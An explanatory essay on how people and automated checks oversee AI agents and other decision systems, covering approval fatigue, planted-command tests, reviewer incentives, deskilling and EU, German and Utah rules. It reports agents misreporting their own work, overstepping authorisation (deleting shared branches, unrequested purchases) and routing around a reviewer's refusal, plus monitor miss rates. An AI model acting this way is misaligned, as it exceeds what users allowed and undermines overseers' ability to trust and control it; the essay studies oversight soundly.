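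Many people who let a coding agent run may not monitor it closely. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 69 percent said they interrupted or redirected the agent when necessary, but 40 percent said they sometimes let it run with little active monitoring. About 42 percent said they sometimes skipped its displayed reasoning or read less of it because of limited time, tiredness or the amount of text. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), another interview study, describes developers' shortcuts for reviewing finished work as imperfect but necessary.

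Relying on the agent's own summary is a tempting shortcut that may be getting riskier. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for problems that led developers to push back. These problems became less common overall, but a growing share of them involved agents reporting their own work inaccurately.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

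According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. This is often called approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request after seeing many.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review. If 99 percent of requests are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 percent of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report an approval rate of almost exactly 99 percent for an automated reviewer at OpenAI, which checks Codex's requests to act outside a restricted area of the computer. The same reviewer stopped about 90 percent of the overreaching actions in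 a set of artificial test cases. Judging a reviewer therefore requires seeing how they handle requests they should refuse.

What people say and how they change their settings provide better evidence of fatigue. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, only 48 percent of those who answered the questions on permissions said they read requests carefully, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. At Anthropic's last count, in June 2026, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

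Prompts can also be useless to someone who reads them, because they usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine even if the script deletes files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, they approved a prompt that didn't tell them enough. Reading the prompt more carefully would have done little to help in those 31 cases.

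### The experiment with a planted command

Anthropic directly tested people's attention to permission prompts by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text was different.

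The testers refused 13.6 percent of these commands. Anthropic ran the same commands past the automated check it calls auto mode, in which a model reviews the agent's actions, and the check blocked 89 percent. Anthropic's counts are enough to fill in the full comparison:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

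Requiring both the automated check and the tester to approve each command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers rarely noticed what the automated check had missed.

The share of dangerous commands that people refused also fell during a session, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the natural explanation for that decline. But people missed more than four in five dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor result, and shorter sessions alone would not fix it.

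The test environment may explain much of the result. The testers had none of their own files at risk and had not worked on the project for long. Someone working on their company's database knows what they asked for and what they could lose, and might react very differently. Because each person saw only one planted command, the test also shows little about how any one tester would do over time. An automated check may also catch a clearly dangerous command more easily than one that is harmful only in context.

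The 89 percent figure also has to be read alongside the rate of false alarms, because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives the false alarm rate for a previous version, which blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. That version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

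An independent experiment shows how much outcomes for users can depend on the set-up. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of those seven actions.

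That is more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers, but the task was easier because the prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 prompts, and overreach was common enough for people to expect it. The actions were mostly mild, and some participants may have welcomed them. For example, nearly nine in ten approved an unrequested phone call to the airport.

Yan also let some participants set rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but keeping these decisions for themselves gave little protection. They approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked them about, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who were asked to approve each action.

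### Careful with plans, casual with actions

Users rejected 39 percent of plans and refused 3 percent of actions, which could reflect a sensible use of attention. A single plan can govern dozens of actions, so a mistake in it can affect many of them. Plans are also easier to read than individual actions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems, identifies prompts for single commands as the least informative.

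People also have information about a plan that the machine lacks, above all what they want. The automated check seems weakest at determining what the user wants. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Under the basic allocation rule, people should judge whether a plan is what they wanted, and the automated check should look for dangerous commands.

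But users may reject a plan because they changed their mind or preferred another approach that was no better, so a rejection doesn't always mean that someone caught a bad plan. Rejection rates also vary between systems. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a system called HULA, in which engineers had to approve a plan before the agent wrote any code, and they approved 82 percent of the plans. Neither figure measures how many bad plans got through. Anthropic planted dangerous commands but not flawed plans, so its experiment can't show whether people are better at reviewing plans than at reviewing commands.

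A sound plan doesn't prevent a harmful action. *Waypoint* cites interviews with developers who sometimes reviewed the code less because they assumed the agent had followed the plan. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had asked an agent to change one project, and the agent changed others in the same workspace too. In an incident at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, but Claude started deleting those on a shared server, which nobody would have predicted from the plan "clean up old branches".

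So concentrating on plans is reasonable if something else reliably checks the agent's actions. Auto mode checks them, though imperfectly. If users switch off permission checks without a substitute, nothing checks the actions, however carefully they read the plan.

Asking people about fewer actions could also make the remaining prompts more useful. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, with one dangerous command in the first half and one in the second. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment, a person would catch the first 17 percent of the time and the second 5 percent, an average of 11 percent. If a filter removed half the prompts, all the remaining ones would come early enough for the 17 percent rate to apply. Even if the filter wrongly let through up to a third of the dangerous commands, the person would still catch more of them than before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same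 conclusion with a more detailed model, in which asking a tiring reviewer about every action is less safe than asking about fewer. In both cases the person still misses most dangerous commands, so most of the protection has to come from the filter.

OpenAI's system goes much further in this direction. In an illustration based on its internal use, Trębacz and colleagues start with 10,000 actions by Codex, of which 720 would have required a person's approval. The automated reviewer allowed 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user was therefore consulted only when the reviewer had refused an action and Codex couldn't find another way to continue. If the reviewer had mistakenly allowed a dangerous action, the user would not have been asked about it.

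### Keeping the high-stakes actions

Many users keep certain actions for themselves because of what could go wrong. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 56 percent would never give an agent full administrator rights. One interviewee preferred to delete files personally, and another would probably change system settings by hand. Deleting a file takes a person only a second, but a mistake may be impossible to undo.

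Anthropic similarly recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on), even with auto mode as the default. This is sensible if the reviewer knows the system and takes time over a few important changes, but much less so if the reviewer behaves like the testers. We can't tell from the experiment which is more likely. More people say they are careful with risky requests than with requests in general, but none of these studies measured whether they catch more of the dangerous ones.

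The closest evidence comes from real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who work on live systems may be the most likely to insist on approving each action. Their sessions would have more opportunities for serious harm in either mode. A fairer comparison would match sessions by what the agent had access to, as Goodall did with types of road.

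Anthropic also had a commercial interest in these results. It makes both the agent and the automated check, and it published the results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default. Its own models did much of the grading in its usage studies. OpenAI's figures have similar problems. Both companies published some unflattering numbers, including the 17 percent of real overreaching actions that Anthropic's earlier check missed. Independent surveys support the claim that people become less careful with prompts, but they rely on self-reports and can't confirm how large the effect is. The comparison between 13.6 and 89 percent rests on one company's test of its own product, and it would be worth having an outside group repeat it with developers working on their own code.

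## How operators perform once the cases are divided

Many estimates of how well a person and a machine would work together, such as the 87 percent accuracy in the photograph experiment, combine answers that each gave alone. This method is sound only if people decide a case equally well whether it comes in the ordinary mix of work or after a machine has declined it. Experiments that test this suggest that they don't.

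### When an AI withholds its answer

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave each of 259 hospital clinicians nine cases of acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath). The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so clinicians had to make three decisions per case.

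Clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. In the other six, an AI rated the likelihood of each condition. About half of the clinicians saw every rating, while the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of ratings that might mislead them. The researchers knew the right diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong rating, plus a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system. The table covers only the decisions for which the system would withhold a rating.

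| | No AI | Ratings shown | Ratings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the ratings prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. People who knew that the AI had abstained therefore behaved differently from people with no AI. The difference in overall accuracy (62 versus 55 percent) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. For these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

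The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld rating did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it to mean that the condition was absent. They could also see the AI's other ratings for the same patient. A clinician who saw that the AI had rated heart failure as likely and deferred on pneumonia might have treated only the heart failure.

Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may help clinicians miss fewer treatments, but the experienced group had more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups properly. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the rise, but only if it made clinicians miss more treatments without making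 them give more unneeded ones.

An earlier experiment found that people were more accurate when told that an AI had deferred to them. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online to look for animals in 80 photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI had deferred on all 80, but participants were told this for only half. They were right 58.4 percent of the time when shown neither the AI's answer nor the fact that it had deferred, and 61.9 percent of the time when told only that it had deferred, perhaps because they expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder.

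The results may differ because of what else people could see. Participants answered a single yes-or-no question about each photograph, so no other ratings could draw their attention away from the one the AI had declined. The participants also differed, and even those who saw no message about a photograph knew that an AI was involved in the task. An organisation that plans to refer doubtful cases to its staff can't assume that the referral will make staff more careful.

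Both studies support hiding the AI's doubtful answers. When Bondi and colleagues showed the AI's answer without mentioning the deferral, accuracy rose by 5.1 points on the photographs the AI had got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it had got wrong. Without seeing the answer, people already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, so showing it could improve their accuracy less. On the photographs the AI got wrong, they did no better than chance without its answer. Many of the cases that were hard for the AI were just as hard for people.

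In both experiments, the machine chose which cases people would decide. Operators who choose their own cases receive no message about a deferral, so neither effect necessarily applies to them. But they still get a different mix of cases, which can also change their decisions.

### Thresholds in a queue of suspicious cases

For *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024), Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand collected 758 old screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three breast radiologists reread the mammograms, first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. They did not know what share showed cancer.

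| | Original screening | New readings without AI | New readings with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer whom radiologists recalled | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Healthy women whom radiologists did not recall | 98% | 67% | 86% |

The researchers think that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in this set and unintentionally became more willing to recall women. That would be a sensible response. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. A woman with that shadow has a 91 percent chance of having cancer if half the women in the queue have it, but only about a 5 percent chance if five in 1,000 do.

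The effect of a lower threshold for recall therefore depends on the queue. Applying the change from the original readings to the new ones without AI gives:

| Queue of 1,000 women | Extra cancers found | Extra healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Half have cancer | 100 | 155 |
| Five have cancer | 1 | 308 |

A radiologist who learned when to recall women from mixed work will recall too few from a queue of suspicious examinations. A radiologist who adjusts to that queue and then covers a colleague's ordinary screening list could recall far too many women. In the Karolinska study, the AI contributed to a problem like the first. Its threshold came from ordinary screening, and it moved the radiologists back towards that threshold, so they recalled fewer healthy women but missed 23 more cancers.

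Prevalence probably doesn't explain the whole change. The original radiologists could see each woman's earlier images and history, while the new readers could not, and the new readers' false alarms didn't send anyone for a biopsy. A queue in which half the cases are cancers is also extreme. If radiologists in the German PRAIM study had set aside every examination that the AI tagged as normal, cancers would have risen from about 6 to about 16 per 1,000 examinations, and any resulting change would probably have been much smaller.

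Vigilance also fades faster in highly demanding tasks, according to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, so a queue with no easy cases may be more tiring.

When targets are rare, people become less willing to report them and miss a larger share of them. Most remedies have failed in laboratory tests, many of which used X-rays of baggage, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes one that seemed to help. Observers first practised on a set with many targets and received full feedback, then searched a set in which targets were rare. An operator who still monitors delegated cases is also looking for rare targets, because a machine given suitable work should seldom make a mistake.

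### Paying people to check a machine that is usually right

Air traffic controllers were less attentive to automated flights, and many users of coding agents become less careful with permission prompts. People may do this because they're tired or complacent, but it can also be a rational response to how their employer pays them. A firm has to pay more for careful review as its AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

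Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer effort worth $1 and catches any error, while a missed error costs the firm $500. The firm can't see whether the reviewer checks, so it pays a bonus for every case that turns out right. If the machine errs on 10 percent of cases, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so a $10 bonus just covers the effort. If the machine errs on 1 percent, the bonus has to be $100 to cover the same effort.

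| Machine's error rate | Harm that checking prevents, per case | Bonus needed, per correct case |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 | $10 |
| 1% | $5 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $1,000 |

At an error rate of 1 percent, a check prevents $5 of harm for $1 of effort, so it's worth doing. But to get operators to check, the firm would have to pay a bonus of $100 a case, almost always for answers that were right anyway. It would lose less money by accepting the errors. In this example, the bonus costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 4.5 percent, although checking itself remains worthwhile down to 0.2 percent.

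The cost is so high because the firm can withhold a bonus but can't charge the reviewer for a mistake. If it could impose a $100 fine for each missed error, a reviewer who always checked would never pay it, and the firm would only need to cover the $1 of effort. Few employers can impose such fines, though the risk of losing a job or a professional licence may have a similar effect.

A more elaborate bonus doesn't solve the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that the pay required grows without limit under any scheme that depends only on whether the final answers are right. Paying for accuracy on a random sample doesn't help either, because machine errors are just as rare in the sample as in the rest of the work.

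Their solution is to plant errors. If the firm secretly replaces the machine's answer with a wrong one in 5 percent of cases and pays the reviewer $20 for each planted error corrected, checking earns the reviewer an average of $1 a case, however rarely the machine errs on its own. Anthropic used planted commands to measure people's vigilance, and the payments here would also give reviewers a reason to be vigilant. However, reviewers must be unable to tell planted errors from real ones, and someone has to make sure the planted errors never reach a customer.

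The model leaves out professional pride and concern for a patient, which can make people check carefully without a bonus. But some evidence suggests that people relax when a machine is good. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, recounts an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly. Those with a worse AI were more alert and improved with practice.

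Selective delegation makes this problem worse for the delegated cases by removing the errors that are easiest to predict. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the machine would get 3.8 percent of the full load wrong, but only 1.7 percent of the cases the operator handed over. If each check costs $1, the necessary bonus rises from about $26 to $59. Dividing the work well is meant to leave fewer errors to catch, but those that remain are the ones the operator did not expect. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let an AI take a task as a valuable skill in itself. An operator with that skill may have little reason to look at a case again after handing it over.

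### Whether keeping hard cases preserves skill

Bainbridge feared that people who only watched a machine would lose the ability to take over from it. Operators who keep the hard cases still practise, so they might maintain their skills or even improve, since they can give those cases more time. But if skill at hard cases depends on doing routine ones, handing over the routine work will eventually worsen their judgement on the hard ones.

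Radiology gives some reason to worry about losing routine work. Expert radiologists seem to detect departures from a mental picture of a normal image, rather than scan the image systematically, according to *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*. Breast radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* stressed the importance of finding a cancer among a wide range of normal appearances, and one said that academic training seldom covers normal cases. A radiologist who delegated every normal examination would stop refreshing their mental picture of a normal image.

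*The Institutional Window* (2026) analyses a model in which people gain skill by working on cases that the AI would get wrong and lose skill when they leave cases to the AI. If each gain is as large as each loss, people have to work on 67 percent of cases to keep their skill constant when the AI errs on half of all cases, and 91 percent when it errs on one in ten.

Choosing the right cases wouldn't help much under these assumptions. An operator who kept only the 100 cases in 1,000 that the AI would get wrong would gain skill from 100 cases and lose it from 900. This assumes that operators learn nothing from cases the AI would get right. If they learn equally from every case they work on, they need to keep only half, no matter how accurate the AI is. Under this model, the disagreement depends on how much skill an operator gains from a hard case compared with a routine one, which nobody seems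 to have measured.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. In other simulator research, pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Operators may therefore keep some skills while others decline, depending on which tasks they still do.

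### Doctors' performance after a period with AI

Most recent measurements of skill loss come from studies of assistance, in which a person still handles every case and receives the AI's suggestions on some of them. These studies are only indirect evidence about delegation, in which a person gets no practice from the delegated cases and decides the rest alone. A doctor with an AI assistant still gets some practice from every case but may learn to depend on the help.

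The best-known study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI.

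The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Busy doctors may have looked less thoroughly. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they look for growths.

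The results with AI are also odd, because such systems have raised detection in many trials. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, less often than before the AI arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. If the drop was real, either the patients or working conditions had changed, or the doctors had declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas declined significantly. The objection is weak for adenomas per examination, which fell by about 20 percent, much like the main measure, in a study too small to rule out chance. It is stronger for advanced adenomas, which doctors found just as often as before.

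Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. That would be just as bad for the patient being examined as a lost skill, but it might be easier to reverse.

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI held steady, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept them. A result from one centre can't rule out a loss of skill elsewhere, but it makes a general loss look less likely than the Polish study alone would suggest.

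In both studies, the doctors still did about half of their examinations without AI. They didn't reserve these for difficult cases, so their unaided practice included the full range of patients. Operators who hand over nearly all their routine work might fare worse, even with the same total hours of practice.

An experiment with logic puzzles comes closer to selective delegation because participants chose when to ask an AI for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that participants asked more often when help was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once help was no longer available. Participants who put in more independent effort tended to gain more ability. The researchers tried to account for initial ability, but those who asked for help may have differed in other ways.

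Random assignment avoids that problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had AI for their first 12 maths problems and then worked without it solved fewer of the later problems than a control group, and gave up on more. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that experiments like this don't establish a lasting loss of skill. It also cites a school trial in which unrestricted AI harmed students' later unaided work, while a tutor that gave more structured help largely avoided the harm. These studies mostly concern people who are still learning. Experienced operators may have more skill to lose, but they may also lose it more slowly.

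An organisation may not notice that its operators have lost skill until the automation fails. In an illustration by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a mediocre automated checker catches 86.8 percent of errors normally and 75 percent when the checker first fails. With an excellent checker, it catches 99.3 percent normally but only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails, because routine practice no longer seems worthwhile. Retraining begins at once, yet the organisation with the better checker is still 6 points behind after ten periods. These figures come from a model, and operators who keep the hard cases would have more practice. But when automation fails, they must also handle the delegated cases, most of which are routine ones they have stopped doing.

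## Rules and checks for divided decisions

Laws on automated decisions mostly give people the power to keep a case or overrule a machine. Few address which cases people keep, or how to find out whether the machine could have handled them.

### The power to leave a system unused

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can override an output, stop the system, or decide "in any particular situation" not to use it. The Act therefore protects selective delegation, whether overseers handle a case themselves from the start or replace the system's output later.

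Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

Organisations have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This seems to assume that such people will use their powers well if they understand the system's limits and know about automation bias. But the bail judges had full authority to override their algorithm, and most of them did worse than it would have. Article 14 does not require an organisation to check whether its operators decide the retained cases better than the system would, or even to record which cases they retained.

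Other parts of the Act require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. But these logs cover only what happens while the system is running. Suppose a recruiter runs 900 of 1,000 applications through a scoring tool and reads the other 100 unaided. The tool's log will have 900 entries. An inspector could find the missing 100 by comparing the log with the list of applicants, but the Act doesn't require that comparison, and neither record would show why the recruiter read those 100 unaided. The tool's provider must also monitor how it performs in use, but will learn mostly from the 900 applications it scored.

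The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless EU or national law makes an exception for police or border authorities. The log must identify the people who checked the match. Lawmakers can therefore require a record of human involvement, but this record leaves out the searches that people decided not to run.

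### Decisions based solely on automation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law with suitable safeguards allows. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision.

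Selective delegation can give two people with similar cases different rights. If a lender's staff hand one application to a machine and decide the other themselves, Article 22 covers only the first applicant.

Wholesale acceptance is harder to classify. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities treat a decision as solely automated if a person routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence on the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In theory, then, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having someone approve every output. But it may be hard to prove that the person had no real influence, because approval records, like those of the bail judges, rarely show how carefully the person looked.

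The guidelines also advise organisations to record, as part of a risk assessment, how much humans are involved and at what stage. An organisation could satisfy this with a sentence saying that staff review doubtful applications, without listing the ones they reviewed.

Under the right to human intervention, people review some automated decisions and may find mistakes. But contested decisions are a poor sample of all automated decisions, because someone wrongly refused a loan has a reason to complain, while someone wrongly granted one will probably keep quiet.

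### Germany's rule for tax returns

Germany has a more complete set of checks. Section 88(5) of its Fiscal Code, in force since 2017, lets tax offices use automated risk-management systems to decide which returns need closer examination. Section 155(4) allows a fully automatic assessment if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The risk-management system must meet at least four requirements.

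| What section 88(5) requires | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Random selection of enough cases for full examination by officials | Errors in returns that looked fine to both the system and the officials |
| Examination by officials of whatever the system flags | Warnings that nobody acts on |
| Power for officials to choose cases for full examination | Relevant facts that aren't in the system's data |
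| Regular review of whether the system meets its aims | Bad or outdated rules |

Officials can use the random cases, but not the flagged ones, to estimate how many errors the system missed. Suppose the system passes 90,000 returns and flags 10,000, and officials find errors in 4,000 of the flagged ones. Nobody yet knows how many returns with errors it passed, even though the system looks good so far. If officials then fully examine 300 random returns from the 90,000 and find errors in six, the best estimate is that the system passed about 1,800 returns with errors. The true number could be between roughly 700 and 3,900.

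Random selection is bad at finding rare problems, though. If 20 of the 90,000 returns used the same unusual tax dodge, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 6 percent chance of including one. An official who knows the local businesses might spot it, which is a good reason to let officials choose cases too. Their choices can't replace the random sample, because the error rate among returns they found suspicious doesn't show how common errors are in the rest.

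The law also requires officials to fully examine the random cases and those they choose themselves. For flagged returns, they need only examine the flagged items, so an official who finds a flagged travel expense correct hasn't confirmed that the rest of the return is right.

The rule doesn't explicitly require a list of the cases that officials take out of automatic processing. But if the system assesses a return before an official takes it, the office can compare the two results. This makes a coverage gap less likely than when an operator takes a case before the system has assessed it.

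However, the law doesn't define "enough" random cases, and tax offices must not publish details of the system if doing so could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. This secrecy makes some sense, since taxpayers who knew what triggered a flag could avoid it. But it also means the public can't tell how many random returns an office examines.

Taxpayers can take their returns out of fully automatic processing by entering information in a field meant for that purpose. This option is unusual. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system rather than the person the decision affects. A taxpayer may know that something about their year was odd before the system or an official could detect it.

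### What a clean audit sample proves

The value of random review depends on how many cases officials examine. If a machine's true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random cases contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if officials find no errors in *n* random cases, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Random cases reviewed | Upper limit if no errors | Upper limit if one error |
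|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These limits depend on the number of cases reviewed and hardly at all on their share of the total, if that share is small. A rule to review 10 percent of cases therefore protects organisations with many cases much better than those with few. A clinic with 50 cases a month would review five, and finding no errors in them would be compatible with an error rate of 45 percent. A company with 100,000 cases would review 10,000, which is probably more than it needs.

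The limit applies only to the group of cases the sample came from. Suppose an operator hands over 9,500 of 10,000 cases and keeps 500. If 300 random cases from the 9,500 contain no errors, the machine's error rate on the delegated cases is probably below 1 percent, but the sample contains no evidence about the other 500. Drawing the 300 from all 10,000 cases wouldn't help much, because only about 15 would be retained cases. Even if the machine got all 15 right in a shadow run, its error rate on retained cases could be as high as 18 percent. If the operator instead sampled 150 cases from each group and found no errors, the limit would be about 2 percent for both.

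The same problem exists inside the delegated group. If 2 percent of those cases are of some unusual kind, a sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if the system gets all six right, its error rate on that kind of case could still be 39 percent. An organisation that worries about a particular kind of case has to sample it separately.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer catches only half of them, 300 clean cases put the true error rate below 2 percent rather than 1. If the reviewer caught only 13.6 percent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the limit would be about 7 percent. A few cases examined carefully by someone who hasn't seen the machine's answer may therefore be better evidence than many quick approvals. If the machine changes, the count should start again.

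### Utah's staged release

Another way to check a machine is staged release, in which people review everything at first and less as evidence builds. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot that lets an AI made by Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the prescriptions go through three stages of physician review.

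The AI's scope is narrow and doesn't widen from stage to stage. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot is for adults, covers only topical treatments and excludes severe acne. The AI can choose only from treatment pathways the programme has approved in advance. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, adds that patients with severe or complex acne will see a human doctor. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company, Nolla, can't use its exemption for anything outside its proposal, and any change needs written approval signed by all the parties.

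The checks, by contrast, loosen over time.

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to the 500th | Review every prescription after the AI has issued it |
| Later patients | Review a sample |

Accounts differ on how often reviews take place. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the middle stage and weekly samples in the last. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's post, describes reviews at least weekly in the middle stage and a 10 percent sample each month in the last. In that version, two physicians independently approve each of the early prescriptions, and in the last stage a physician also reviews every case that involves a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians,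 no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Loosening the checks while keeping the scope fixed is sensible, because the results from early patients are then evidence about later ones. If the pilot added new conditions as it removed checks, the new patients would get less protection because of results from patients unlike them. The company already hopes to expand. Its chief medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he would like to include patients from age 13 and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections. Each of these would be a new class of cases with no clean results so far.

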